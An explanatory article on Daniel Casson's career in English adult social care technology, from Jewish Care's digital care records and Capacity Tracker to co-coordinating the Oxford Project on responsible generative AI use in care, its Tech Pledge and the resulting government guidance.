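# Daniel Casson: career in digital social care and work on generative AI

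## Who is Daniel Casson, and how did he come to work in social care?

Daniel Casson is a UK consultant who helps adult social care organisations adopt digital technology. He runs his own firm, Casson Consulting, and is one of three joint coordinators of the Oxford Project, a collaboration on the responsible use in care of generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request, such as ChatGPT). In *AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (2025), the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI introduced him as a specialist in integration, which here means joining up health services with social care. He came to this work after an Arabic degree, development work in the Balkans and about twelve years at a London charity.

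### Adult social care in England

Adult social care is practical, social and emotional support for adults with a disability, an illness or some other need. Much of it is everyday help, such as getting someone out of bed and dressed, making lunch or checking that they have taken their tablets. People receive it in care homes, in their own homes or in places such as day centres. In England, most care providers (the organisations that run these services) are private companies or charities, ranging from a family with a single care home to national chains. A regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), registers and inspects them.

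Social care is funded very differently from health care. The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and treats patients largely for free. For social care, the local council first assesses what a person needs and then looks at their income and savings. It pays some or all of the cost for people with little money, and everyone else pays for their own care. The NHS covers the full cost for people whose main need is a health need, but few qualify. Relatives also provide a great deal of unpaid care.

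Councils may pay less for care than it costs to provide. Marcus Sperber, who chairs Jewish Care, the charity where Casson used to work, wrote in *A morning in the life of the people who make Jewish Care* that councils short of money funded many of its care home residents, and that the charity had to find ways to cover the shortfall. According to Jewish Care's *Annual Review 2018/19* (2019), the charity took in £33.3 million from its services in the year to March 2019 and spent £49.6 million on them before depreciation. It relied on donations and legacies for much of the £16.3 million difference. Council rates explain only part of that difference, because the charity also ran a helpline and social work teams that donors paid for entirely, according to its *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018).

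Care providers have to keep a care plan for each person, setting out what help they need and how they like things done, along with daily notes of what happened. For a long time staff kept these records on paper. A digital care record keeps them on a computer system. Under the definition in NHS North East and North Cumbria's *What is a Digital Social Care Record?*, authorised people inside the organisation and in the person's wider circle of care can also share the information securely and in real time. In a care home, for example, a care worker might log a resident's drink on a handset while giving it, and a colleague on the next floor could see the entry straight away. The Department of Health and Social Care's *digitisation is the power to improve care* (2023) listed other uses, including sharing hospital discharge notes and changes in medication. The government already wanted 80% of registered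 providers in England to have such a system by March 2024, a deadline it later moved to March 2025.

### From Arabic to a care charity

This account of Casson's early career relies on what he told Liam Palmer, a care home manager, in a podcast interview, *Digital Care Technology* (Palmer, 2021). Palmer released the episode on 16 June 2021 as *Daniel Casson from Casson Consulting* (Care Quality, 2021), and a transcript followed in October. The conversation is friendly, both speakers like care technology, and Casson was recalling events from up to 25 years earlier. He describes his motives vividly but gives little detail about dates and employers.

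Casson studied Arabic at university, which took him to Egypt, where he lived and worked for four years in the mid-1990s. He told Palmer that the "great inequality in society" there made him want to work on the problem. He moved into international development and then went to Bosnia and Kosovo, in the former Yugoslavia, both of which had been through war in the 1990s. He remembered how people had turned against each other, and what that did to families and to mental health.

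He says he then went to work for Jewish Care because inequality was also "on my own doorstep". At some point he also took an MBA, concentrating on business efficiency and on how charities and other not-for-profit organisations could work together more closely. The MBA is probably the part of his background most clearly connected to his job at Jewish Care, where he was business development manager. An undated speaker biography from the conference organiser Convenzis gives him a more senior title, head of business development, for his whole time there. He may have been promoted to that position, or someone may have changed the title when writing up his career history.

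Jewish Care describes itself as the largest health and social care charity serving the Jewish community in London and the South East. When Casson was there, it ran care homes, community centres and day centres, and provided home care and services for Holocaust survivors and for people with dementia. In 2018 it had more than 1,300 staff and 3,000 volunteers.

Casson describes part of his job there as "managing the business", though he adds that the registered managers (whom the CQC holds responsible for running each service day to day) were already very good at their work. He also brought people in to see what the charity did, including officials from the Department of Health, in the hope that they would build models from it. Jewish Care listed advising the department on its digital strategy among its achievements for 2017/18.

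The visit he remembers best was by a delegation from Kenya, which was setting up a health system at the time and wanted to see how health and social care worked in practice. Casson advised them to make social care part of the system from the start, reasoning that the founders of the NHS in 1948 could not have foreseen how important it would become. This is a little generous to the founders, since legislation of the same year did deal with residential care for older people. It made councils responsible for that care and allowed them to charge for it, and health and social care have been separate ever since. His advice to the Kenyans still holds, and joining up the two systems has been a theme of his work since that visit.

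### Feeding the data back

Casson gave two answers when Palmer asked how he had become involved in the electronic side of care. The first concerned business data and his wish to put limited resources where they would do the most good.

At the time, Jewish Care ran thirteen care homes and five home care services, each of which produced information in its daily work. Casson wanted to combine this information and give it back to the registered managers so that they could see where their service might improve. He brought in technology people from outside, showed them the charity's data, and asked how he could use it to give managers and care teams the best information possible. He told Palmer, "We're a people business", meaning that the purpose of the data was to support care.

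Care homes send plenty of information to head office, councils and the regulator, but a manager may never get it back in a form that helps with day-to-day work. Casson's idea was to return it to managers in a form they could use. With eighteen services in one organisation, a manager could also in principle compare one home with another, though he does not claim that anyone did.

He gave no example of a figure he fed back or of a service that changed because of one, so it is hard to judge how well the idea worked. The charity's published aims suggest what would have been useful. In 2018/19 Jewish Care was trying to fill its new housing schemes, cut staff vacancies, and reduce complaints and empty beds by speeding up admissions to its homes, all of which a manager can track month by month.

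The job was unfinished when he left. The same review listed finding outside agencies to help the charity "harness the large amount of data" from its new electronic care plans as a future aim. Casson had been asking outsiders for much the same help for years, and the new records gave the charity far more data to ask about.

### Bringing in digital care records

His second answer was those records, which Jewish Care introduced while he was there. He told Palmer that watching this happen was when he began to realise that the technology would "revolutionize what we do". He does not claim to have led the project. *Careline* (2016), Jewish Care's supporters' magazine, reported that the charity had hired its first Digital Transformation Manager, Lisa Jacobs, by the summer of 2016. Casson concluded from the episode that an organisation should introduce such a system responsibly, one phase at a time,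 and should involve people in the decisions.

Nourish, the company that supplied the software, later published an account of the phased introduction. In *Case Study*, Hibbert (2020) interviewed two members of Jewish Care's staff, Ffion and Paul. Before committing, the charity looked at the choice "from all sides" and sent people to other homes that already used the software. It then introduced the system across ten homes between August 2017 and about November or December 2018. The interviewees called this roughly one home a month. The actual pace was slower, but two of the homes had more than 100 beds, and the charity split those into smaller parts for training. Staff learned the handsets first and the desktop version afterwards. Each person got one hour of training. The interviewees had doubted that this would be enough, and they were surprised that most people had picked up the system after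 a day.

Some older staff were frightened of the system at first, and the charity worried that people would resign over it, but Hibbert's interviewees said that no one did. Staff generally said that they could record things faster and spend more time with residents, though some still missed paper. The CQC inspected three times during the changeover, when the homes were using little more than the daily notes, and the inspectors seemed to like getting answers on the spot.

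This is a supplier's marketing, so it was unlikely to include a disaster. It does support Casson on phasing. Its support for involving people in the decisions is less clear. The visits and the talk of "everyone's priorities" suggest that people were involved, but the interviewees did not describe how a care worker or a resident could have changed the outcome.

### What the records changed

Casson's first example of a benefit is the handover, when one shift of care workers passes responsibility to the next. When handovers are done on paper or by word of mouth, a tired worker at the end of a long shift has to remember what matters about each resident. If nobody mentions that a resident ate very little all day, the night staff may not find out. With a digital record, they can read the day's entries themselves. Casson told Palmer that the constant flow of information made handovers easier and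 helped staff get to know what people liked.

Jewish Care reported the same thing at the time, saying that shift changeovers ran faster because the system updated instantly. An internal evaluation found that a "significant amount of staff" saw a very positive impact on the quality of care and on record keeping. The review gives no number for either claim. It would be good to know how many minutes a handover took before and after, and also whether staff missed fewer things, since a quick handover can still be a poor one.

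His other example is safeguarding, which means protecting adults from abuse and neglect. Councils have a legal duty to look into such concerns, as Jewish Care's magazine explained in 2016 to a reader who feared that a cleaner was taking control of an elderly neighbour's money. When a concern arises inside a care home, somebody has to establish who was on duty, what they saw and when they wrote it down. Casson claims that this review, like reviewing a complaint, is much easier when all the information sits in one system. Hibbert's interviewees likewise said that finding a particular note could once take all day and that they could now do it right away. But a search finds only what staff entered, and neglect can leave a gap in the notes.

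Casson gave the handover example when he was describing Jewish Care. He gave the safeguarding example a little later, after Palmer asked him to explain digital care planning in general, and by then he was also drawing on staff teams he had worked with elsewhere.

He would like such a record to become a hub, connected to information from a person's GP and therapists, and even to information about their food preferences. Families could join in, and people could help to write their own care plans, which he thought worked especially well with adults of working age. He said "potentially" several times when describing these ideas, and Jewish Care had nothing so ambitious in 2018. It had daily notes and care plans on handsets, and a pilot scheme for recording medication.

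### When was he at Jewish Care?

Casson told Palmer that he worked for the charity for 12 years. Palmer had said 13 earlier in the same conversation, and Casson had not corrected the figure. The Convenzis biography also lists 12 years, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so that figure may also come from Casson.

His start date, which he put "back in the early 2000s", is much less certain than his end date. In *Daniel Casson*, his profile at the Global Observatory of Long-Term Care (GOLTC), he dates the founding of Casson Consulting to April 2019, which agrees with his remark to Palmer that he had been freelance for a year before the pandemic. He also described being employed one day and independent the next, so there can't have been a long gap between the two. Twelve years back from April 2019 is 2007, and thirteen is 2006. If he had started in, say, 2003, he would have stayed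 for sixteen years, and neither he nor Palmer suggested anything like that.

The figure of 13 care homes helps a little in dating his work on feeding data back to managers. Jewish Care had 11 registered homes in the year to March 2018, ten a year later and nine according to its *Annual Report & Accounts* (2025). So he probably did this work earlier in his time there, before the digital records arrived. The figure doesn't show whether he started in 2003 or 2007.

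The best estimate is that he joined the charity in about 2007. The figure of 12 years there appears twice and fits a dated event, whereas people often use "early 2000s" loosely for any year in that decade. A staff notice or annual report from the year he joined would settle the date. If the estimate is right, digital care records arrived near the end of his time at the charity. The first home started using them in August 2017, the last was ready around the end of 2018, and he was working for himself a few months later.

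## What did he do as a digital social care consultant from 2019?

Casson left Jewish Care and set up Casson Consulting in April 2019. He told Palmer that no single moment had persuaded him to leave. He called the move a "leap of faith". He had a few possible places to find work but didn't know how it would turn out, which he found both scary and liberating.

His GOLTC profile lists his clients as care organisations, councils, health bodies, the sector's umbrella organisations and technology companies. He also works with people who draw on care, the sector's phrase for those who receive it. He helped care providers plan their use of technology and helped technology companies that wanted to sell to them. Advising both buyers and sellers carries a risk of a conflict of interest, and Casson spoke openly about doing both. He said he worked with ADL Smartcare, a company concerned with what people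 can still do for themselves in daily life. He also named My Home Life, which trains registered managers, and where his message was that technology is your friend.

He had been freelance for about a year when the pandemic began. He said it helped him because people who would once have expected to meet in person were now willing to talk online. He could join a webinar with 200 people or a round table with ten. Social care also had a much higher public profile, and by mid-2021 he was spending a lot of his time explaining to people from health technology how different social care was from health care. Some care homes now used Facebook and Zoom to keep in touch with families and the local community, but he acknowledged that the limits on visiting had done real harm.

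### One month's projects

The fullest account of this work is a blog post, Care England's *What does Digital Social Care Mean*, in which Casson tried to explain his job by listing what he had done in the past month. The post is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it in 2021, because he signed it as director of a conference called Digital Care Tech 21 and was working on a policy report that was under way in April 2021. Most of the jobs he listed were unfinished, so the post is better evidence of how he spent his time than of what he achieved.

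One client was a council that was bringing a care home back into use and planning two new ones for older people. It wanted them to be digital models for other homes to copy. Casson's team interviewed care professionals, technology suppliers and homes that were already digitally advanced. One idea was a wrist monitor that tracks a resident's vital signs continuously. He noted that this raised moral, ethical and practical questions. These might include whether being able to detect a resident's decline overnight without waking her justifies monitoring her all day, and who would respond to alarms at night. Because Casson did not name the council, it is hard to find out whether the homes opened or what technology it installed in them.

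He also sat on an advisory group at NHSX, then the NHS's digital policy unit. The group met every three months to exchange news, and at its latest meeting, members had discussed how to encourage care providers who were starting to look at AI. He worked more closely with the NHSX team responsible for digital care records. NHSX said only 40% of care providers used such records and wanted all of them to do so by March 2024. The government's later target was 80%. Casson was about to help assess bids from integrated care systems (regional partnerships of NHS bodies and councils) to join a programme encouraging local providers to adopt the records.

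He was preparing a talk for Enterprise Ireland, the Irish government's export agency, to companies that wanted to sell digital products to social care in the UK. He planned to explain how the market worked and how to enter it. A company used to selling to a health service would need this explanation because care providers in England mostly choose their own software.

Casson's remaining job was to make it easier for larger care providers to complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an online self-assessment in which an organisation checks how well it protects personal information and then publishes the result. A national programme called Better Security, Better Care was trying to get every care provider to complete it. Casson told Palmer that the toolkit was a "gateway" because a provider that published its result could use the NHS's secure email and order medication online for residents.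 He also cited a recent cyber attack on Ireland's health service as a reason to take data security seriously.

### Why staff typed the same data several times

Casson was also working that month on Capacity Tracker, a website where care providers report their situation to the NHS and the government. According to Care England's *Capacity Tracker*, an NHS support unit called NECS developed it with NHS England to find care homes with room for patients who were ready to leave hospital. When the pandemic began, the government needed information from care homes quickly. Many of them already used the tracker, so officials added questions on Covid-19, protective equipment and staffing. Providers had to complete it regularly to get money from the government's Infection Control Fund.

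By February 2021 the Capacity Tracker had 182 questions, according to Care England's *Prioritising Capacity Tracker question* (2021), which collected its members' views. Most of them were fed up. They accepted that some questions were essential, including those on empty beds and vaccinations, but saw no point in entering staffing figures every day, or in answering weekly questions about the infection control money when most of the answers never changed. New questions had appeared without warning on 8 February, and many providers did not have the information to hand.

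The tracker was supposed to be the single place where councils and the NHS looked for this information, but many of them went on asking for it separately. If a resident moved out, for example, staff would record this in the home's own system and then enter the empty bed in Capacity Tracker. The council or the local NHS might also want it in a regional spreadsheet, and the staff who find places for people might still ring to ask whether the home had a bed. Manchester had just set up its own tracker. Care England did not explain why local bodies kept asking separately. Perhaps they wanted extra details, or did not trust the national figures to be up to date.

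Providers got little benefit from the data they supplied. Many did not know who could see it, and when councils rang with queries about it, providers could not open the same reports. Care England's first principle for any data collection was that providers should benefit from it. Casson had wanted something similar at Jewish Care, where he tried to return data to managers. He may have influenced the principle, though Care England did not credit him.

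He represented Care England on the tracker's steering board. Care England says it argued for providers to have access to the data they entered, which they got in April 2021, and helped reduce the number of questions. These results are more definite than most connected with his consultancy, but Casson's own share in them is unclear because Care England claims them for the organisation and his colleague Louis Holmes was also working on the tracker.

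### Taking the data straight from care software

Casson proposed collecting the data once. If a home had already recorded an empty bed or a sick care worker in its own software, a computer could pass that on to Capacity Tracker. During the month he described, he hosted a meeting of software suppliers to see whether this was possible.

NHS Digital, which ran the NHS's national computer systems, had already tried something similar in 2020 and 2021, as Casson explained in *Cultivating the seeds of change in adult social care*. Three suppliers took part: Nourish (which had supplied Jewish Care), Person Centred Software and everyLIFE Technologies. NHS Digital combined figures on capacity, staffing and sickness from a few providers' systems and showed the results on a dashboard, which it updated daily. The trial required very little extra work from care staff.

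He called the pilot "largely successful" and reported that the providers were happy with it. They could see that it might let them compare their service with others and spot trends early. He thought the same method could track everyday problems such as dehydration, falls and damaged skin. He also reported that the analysts received only totals, not data about individuals, which made it harder to check whether their assumptions and results made sense.

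Slides from December 2020, published by NIHR ARC West (2020), a health research partnership, are separate evidence that the pilot took place. They describe a Covid-19 dataset drawn from care management systems, with data already flowing. They list less typing as a "perceived" benefit, and consent and data quality among the main challenges. Nobody had yet decided whether to use the dataset more widely. The only evidence that the pilot succeeded is Casson's description, and he gave no figures for how many providers took part, how accurate the data was or how much time it saved. He did not claim to have run the pilot himself.

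The idea also had limits that a better-funded trial would not have removed. If only 40% of providers had digital records, the other 60% would still have had to type in their data. Even with a direct feed into Capacity Tracker, providers would still have had to fill in the regional spreadsheets unless councils agreed to stop asking for them.

It does not seem to have replaced manual reporting. After the Infection Control Fund ended in April 2022, fewer providers completed the tracker, and from August the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) made some of the questions compulsory, with fines as a last resort. DHSC's *Adult social care provider information provisions*, guidance from November 2022 or later, requires providers to review their data every month and save the page even when nothing has changed. This suggests that someone still enters the data by hand, although monthly reporting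 is a much lighter burden than daily reporting.

### Advising the sector and writing about it

Much of this work centred on Care England, which Casson advised on digital transformation, though his exact title varies between biographies. He was probably writing for its members by the end of 2020, as one post on its digital blog mentions the strain that providers had been under for the past nine months. Other posts listed by Care England cover the value of digitising office work, learning from other providers, and cyber security. In one, he recalled presenting to the board of the CQC, the care regulator.

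Through Care England, he also joined the executive of Digital Social Care, which gives care providers free guidance on technology and was later renamed the Digital Care Hub. NHS Digital funded it at first, and then the members of an alliance of care provider associations took it on. It ran a website and a helpdesk, and much of the work on the security toolkit was done through it.

His main piece of policy writing was for Public Policy Projects, a think tank. According to his Convenzis biography, he drafted its paper *The future of social care: Turning rhetoric into reality*, and Damian Green, a Conservative MP and former First Secretary of State, chaired the work. In *Covid-19*, a parliamentary debate on 22 April, Green (2021) told MPs that he was chairing an investigation of social care for the think tank. Walter (2026), in *Damian Green on the government's odds of finally fixing social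 care*, also mentions that Green chaired such a commission. In a post about his month, Casson refers to "writing the report", which covered the future of social care, its funding and innovation. The project and Green's part in it are therefore well established, but the claim that Casson drafted the paper comes from a speaker biography that he probably supplied, and the biography doesn't specify how much of the final text he wrote.

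In his speech, Green, the commission's chair, complained that prime ministers had been calling social care urgent for nearly a quarter of a century without fixing it, which may explain the paper's title. He saw plenty of useful technology but "no discernible strategy" for introducing it. Like Casson, he also wanted independent care providers to have a voice inside the new integrated care systems. Green later chaired another Public Policy Projects report, *A care system for the future* (2023), which is specifically about digital technology in care. It is easy to confuse with the earlier paper, but nothing connects Casson with drafting it.

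In 2021 Casson organised a conference on care technology for LaingBuisson, which publishes news and analysis of the health and care market. He told Palmer that it was the first conference of its kind he had organised, and that he wanted people who used the technology at work to explain what it did. He later directed the company's Social Care Conference, according to his article in LaingBuisson News. In *Direction of travel*, before the company's Innovation in Care conference, he asked four people in the sector for their views on joining up health and care. He also co-hosted a podcast, *Talking Care*, and talked about how he came to start his firm in the first episode of the second series of another, *Redefining Care*.

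### What he thought technology was for

Before generative AI arrived, Casson judged care technology mainly by whether it gave carers, including relatives as well as paid staff, what he called "the gift of time". A care worker who spends less of a shift writing notes can spend more of it with the people she looks after. Jewish Care's staff generally reported that digital records gave them more time. But a care home that is short of money could use the time saved to manage with fewer staff, rather than to give residents more attention. Capacity Tracker, also a digital tool, took time away from care.

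He worried about how providers chose technology. Until about 2020, he told Palmer, there were no common standards for care technology, so buyers had to trust the supplier's claims about its product. A small care home has no technical staff to check whether a system can exchange information with a GP's, or what support will follow the sale. By mid-2021 he thought this was improving. He credited the Professional Record Standards Body, which sets standards for care records, and NHSX, which now had a list of approved suppliers of digital care records. He also recommended DTAC, NHSX's new set of questions for assessing any digital product. His support for standards seems right, and the direct feed he wanted for Capacity Tracker would need them too, because three companies' software can only produce one reliable total if they all count empty beds the same way.

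He also hoped that better data would help the sector get more money. In his article on the pilot, he argued that the best case for adequate funding would be evidence of what care providers do for people's quality of life. But Green, who has sat in government, told Walter that the Treasury treats social care as one more "needy voice" and has a fixed view that the sector is not in crisis. Good figures might change that view in time, but lack of data is only part of the problem.

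Casson believed above all that innovation should start with the person receiving care. Working on the Public Policy Projects paper had made him surer of this, and he wanted designers to ask whether people wanted or needed what they were making. He told Palmer that everyone depends on other people to some degree, and that a good digital tool can help someone stay independent for longer as their abilities decline. In his view, people who already run their lives from a phone should not have to give that up when they move into a care home. His own projects did not always show this principle clearly. When he listed the people his team had interviewed about the council's model homes, he mentioned care professionals, suppliers and other care homes, but no one who might live in the model homes.

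## How did he move into generative AI, and what did he do in the Oxford Project?

Casson was interested in AI before ChatGPT came out. In his 2021 interview, he told Palmer that software could learn people's patterns and use them to predict "potential deterioration", so that carers could help them avoid it. He was describing machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data, rather than generative AI, which produces new content such as text. For example, such a system might detect that a woman who lives alone has started getting up four times a night, and alert someone to check whether she has an infection.

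He didn't think the sector was close to using AI widely. In *Intelligent automation in social care*, which he wrote soon after a LaingBuisson conference on care technology, he called talk of AI "often not realistic" for people working in care. He suggested that some organisations could aim instead for "intelligent automation", a phrase from a panel he had organised at the conference. The term usually means having software take over routine tasks.

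Casson's presentation to the CQC board had been about AI, and he wrote afterwards that it was "very encouraging" that the regulator was listening. AI had also come up in the NHSX advisory group he sat on. NHSX's AI Lab found that social care was generally behind health care in adopting AI, and most of the projects in its collection of case studies were still pilots.

These discussions probably helped Casson see early what ChatGPT could mean for care, but that is an inference. When he and his colleagues explained how the Oxford Project began, they started with ChatGPT and did not mention his earlier work on AI.

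### Why the coordinators called a meeting

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a care home that wanted AI would normally have bought it from a supplier. Afterwards, a care worker could ask a chatbot on her own phone to draft a care plan, possibly without her manager's knowledge.

Casson's fellow coordinators were Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Katie Thorn, project lead at the Digital Care Hub. In a guest post for Charity Digital, the three wrote that the sector had made mistakes by bringing in new technology without involving all the groups it affected. They wanted to avoid repeating this with generative AI, and knew that between them they could bring together people from very different parts of social care. Reuben College, where Green was a research fellow, and the institute agreed to host the meeting.

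They did not say whose idea it was. In his GOLTC profile, Casson calls himself a co-founder and describes his niche as bringing together people from across social care. That fits what the project needed at the start, and he already had ties to the Digital Care Hub through its executive.

### The Oxford Statement

The three coordinators led a meeting of about 30 people at Reuben College on 1 February 2024. The meeting produced the Oxford Statement on the responsible use of generative AI in adult social care, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024). In the statement, the group noted that people were already using chatbots to write care plans and meeting notes.

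The group divided the risks into two kinds. Some come from the technology itself, since a chatbot can reproduce bias or give false or unsafe information. Others come from careless use. For instance, a manager might paste a resident's personal details into a public chatbot, use it to write about someone who has not given informed consent, or put a chatbot's care plan into practice without checking it. The group warned that such mistakes could affect people's human rights, privacy and safety from abuse and neglect.

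They wanted a shared framework for responsible use by autumn 2024. They also asked for practical guidelines, a plan to train the whole sector, a list of existing uses, lessons from other countries, and clarity about the government's and the regulator's positions. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that no guidelines then existed for care providers, developers or people who use care services. The project relied on volunteers to lead its working groups, and the framework came out in March 2025, some months late.

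The published list of endorsers has 26 entries, and the project later put the number at over 30. The list includes provider bodies such as Care England and the Homecare Association, the association of council directors of adult social services (ADASS), the Care Workers' Charity, individual care companies, and software suppliers such as The Access Group and System C. Casson was already close to several endorsers, since he advised Care England, was involved with the Digital Care Hub and owned Casson Consulting. The coordinators said that people who use care came to the roundtable, but no organisation on the list is obviously run by them. The group promised to bring in more of them afterwards.

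### How the project worked

A steering group set the direction and working groups did most of the drafting. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, the project's white paper, describes separate groups for people with lived experience of care, care workers, care providers and technology suppliers. Other groups worked on ethical principles and on a way to evaluate how care organisations govern AI. A further group then examined all of their work. Anyone could join, but private technology companies sat on the steering group under special terms to prevent them from gaining an unfair advantage over competitors.

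The project used co-production, which means designing something with the people it affects as equal contributors. In May 2024 care workers from England, Wales and Scotland met at Reuben College, and the meeting led to a statement of what they expected from AI. The Care Workers' Charity's *Launch of New Guidance and Statement of Expectations by Care Workers* names the charity, the institute and Thorn as the meeting's hosts, so they deserve more credit for the statement than Casson does.

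The project also interviewed care workers. Many had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure what their employer allowed. Workers who used it often did so for written work, particularly if English was not their first language. Some looked up the symptoms of people they cared for to get ideas about what might be wrong. Others talked to chatbots about their problems. Many worried that they did not fully understand the technology's limits or might breach someone's privacy.

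The whole collaboration met in Oxford to agree a definition of responsible AI use in care. Its members considered AI use in or around a person's care responsible if it supports the basic values of care and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach them. Those values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. The members chose to consider the purpose of care before asking what AI might do about problems such as staff shortages.

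This is a sensible order, but the definition doesn't settle hard cases. A sound monitor in a bedroom may spare a resident the nightly checks that wake her, but it may also pick up conversations she would rather keep private. Her wellbeing and her privacy both count under the definition, but it includes no way to weigh them against each other, and people can disagree about what makes a breach unfair.

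Sources give different numbers of contributors. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI in social care* gives over 50 individuals and organisations, while the white paper and Rivers (2025), in *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025*, both give over 70. The higher figure has better support, but it counts individuals and organisations together, so it does not show how many people took part.

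### The summit of March 2025

More than 150 people came to the project's first summit in Oxford on 27 March 2025. Stephen Kinnock, then the care minister, sent a video message in which he spoke of data analytics that could help predict and prevent crises, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford summit paves way for ethical AI in social care*. Casson had described something similar to Palmer four years earlier.

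The project launched its guidance there as a set of "I" and "We" statements describing good use of AI. People who draw on care, and those who work in it, can use the "I" statements to check whether an organisation is using technology responsibly. Care providers and technology companies can check whether the "We" statements describe how they work. A group produced the guidance, and the white paper credits the people with lived experience in particular.

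The collaboration also issued a Call to Action with six points:

1. Everyone should use the guidance.
2. People working on generative AI in care should keep collaborating, with people who draw on care taking an active part.
3. UK governments should work with regulators on rules and accountability, and name a body to fill the gaps.
4. Governments should build up support for inclusive innovation in care technology.
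5. They should help new business models to develop, because small care providers have little power beside large technology companies.
6. The Department of Health and Social Care should make sure that its promised standards for care technology are ethical and fit existing law.

Four of the six depend on government, so the project could not deliver most of them itself.

Casson's personal share in the white paper is clearer. Its citation lists Caroline Green, Thorn, John Boyle, Kate Jopling and Casson as authors, and Rivers gives the same five. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care Summit* leaves out Boyle, probably by mistake, since the paper's own list is the better authority. None of these sources shows which parts Casson wrote.

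In the paper's example of a chatbot error, someone asks how to help a person up after a fall, and the answer sounds reasonable but is not the safest method. Good practice in care also changes, and a model may keep recommending the old way for a while. New care workers may be less likely than experienced ones to spot such mistakes.

At the summit Casson and Thorn ran an interactive session on how to reward people who create AI tools and how to make the tools easier to get. They stressed that people with lived experience help to build trust. Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University* records worries from the session that AI might increase inequality, that people might concentrate on the technology and forget what humans need to do, and that organisations might cut costs in the name of efficiency. The write-up does not name who raised these worries, so they may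 not be Casson's. Audience members stressed that care is a human activity.

Peter Zein, who advises Kent council from his own experience of care, also spoke about inequality in another session. He said AI was fine "if you can talk or use your fingers" and that manufacturers were forgetting people who can't. But he also said that without the technology he could not have been there to speak.

Members of the collaboration also disagreed about personal data. Boyle, one of Casson's co-authors, argued that people should share it because personalised care needs it and the benefits justify the risks. Kate Hamblin, who directs a research centre called the Centre for Care, replied in effect that people cannot meaningfully consent if they can't see how a system uses their data. Hamblin's objection seems stronger, at least until suppliers can explain how their systems use data in terms a resident or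 her family would understand.

### What suppliers promise in the Tech Pledge

The Tech Pledge is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that sell AI tools to the care sector. The project launched it at the 2025 summit. The Digital Care Hub's *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care*, a set of slides from March 2026, gives its seven headings:

1. Ethical innovation
2. Responsible use of data, and promoting its responsible use in the company's software
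3. Inclusivity and diversity
4. Transparency
5. Learning continuously and working with others
6. Accountability
7. Developing products responsibly

The second heading covers four further topics: working with users and educating them, transparency (again), training, and managing risks and incidents. These matter in practice because if an AI tool leaves a resident's allergy out of a care plan, the home needs to know whom to tell, how fast the supplier will act and whether it will warn other customers. But the topics are broad, and most companies could agree to all seven without changing their products.

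The technology suppliers' working group wrote the pledge. Casson stated in his GOLTC profile, from about autumn 2025, that he chairs this group, but he may not have led it at the time of the pledge. The white paper thanks five working-group leads by name, including Boyle but not Casson. He may have taken over later, or chaired meetings while someone else led the drafting. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to credit the pledge to the group than to him.

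Care Talk reported in 2025 that "several suppliers" had signed and that the organisers expected more, but did not name the suppliers. The Digital Care Hub's slides a year later did not list the signatories or give their number. A care home manager who wants to buy from a signatory therefore has to ask each supplier.

Nobody appears to check whether the companies keep their promises. Care Talk said that suppliers can show their commitment by signing the pledge, but mentioned no audit, complaints process or penalty. The slides include accountability as a heading but don't name anyone to whom companies are accountable. The most likely consequence of breaking the pledge would be embarrassment, and only if a customer knew that the company had signed.

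The organisers may be relying on buyers to put pressure on suppliers. On 30 September 2025 the Digital Care Hub held a free webinar on the pledge, *Pledge or Perish*, for care home owners, registered managers and others who choose technology. The topics included case studies and the role of accountability. Buyers could use the seven headings as questions in sales meetings, and a supplier with no answer on training or incidents might lose the sale. This could do some good, though the webinar's title overstates the effect.

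A pledge without checks leaves buyers relying on the supplier's word, which is the problem Casson had described to Palmer in 2021. It may still have been the right first step, since a voluntary project has no power to inspect companies and suppliers might not have agreed to anything stricter. Publishing the names of signatories, each with a contact for complaints, would be an easy improvement.

There was also a possible conflict of interest, because suppliers drafted promises about their own conduct, and Casson, who chairs their group, works with technology companies as a consultant. As a safeguard, the co-production group examined every working group's output. It would be useful to know what that group changed in the pledge.

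Casson chaired a 40-minute session on the pledge at the second summit, at Rhodes House in Oxford on 26 March 2026. The agenda in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Social Care Summit* lists three speakers: Anna Steffeney, Peter Otto and Isaac Samuels, who co-chairs the National Co-production Advisory Group. Samuels's place on the panel suggests that the organisers wanted to hear from more than just suppliers. It is unclear from the agenda whether anyone asked the companies for evidence of what they had done since signing.

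### How the project became an alliance

The organisers announced a successor at the 2025 summit that would work on practical questions such as how to evaluate AI tools, govern their use and support staff. People could opt in when they endorsed the Call to Action or signed the Tech Pledge, which gave suppliers another reason to sign.

The AI Alliance in Care took about a year to appear. In December 2025 the institute brought care leaders back to Oxford to review the project's guidance and decide what to do next, and the agenda for this second summit scheduled a presentation of the new alliance. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Caroline Green described the alliance as a "community of good practice" that came out of the Oxford Project and was producing recommendations for technology companies and care providers on how to govern AI.

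Accounts differ on whether the alliance is a new body or the project under another name. Casson expected the project to be renamed the AI In Social Care Alliance, and The Access Group wrote that it "has now become" the alliance. The institute says that the project led to a new alliance. techUK's *AI in social care*, the programme for a training day in November 2026, calls its partner the AI in Care Alliance. These names almost certainly refer to the same community.

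### Did the government use the project's work?

On 29 September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care*. Its summary credits the Oxford Project with bringing the sector together to discuss the ethics of AI, and links to the guidance the project co-produced. The summary does not name Casson, but on 23 October the institute welcomed the news that the outputs of a project hosted by Green, Thorn and Casson were "part of the official government guidance".

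That is a little generous. The department recommends the project's work to care providers, which is a success for a collaboration that set out to fill a gap in official advice, but linking to the "I" and "We" statements does not make them government rules. The link may not have been new, either. Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published* explains that the September text updates an earlier version from another website, and that version may already have mentioned the project.

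Some of the department's advice is close to the project's. It warns that there is little evidence so far that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, and says that a member of staff must review any plan it helps to produce. But the department also describes AI sensors as able to "think independently", much like a human, whereas the white paper explains that chatbots do not understand the world. Sensors and chatbots are different systems, but a care worker who believes that a sensor thinks may be less inclined to check on a resident when it raises no alarm.

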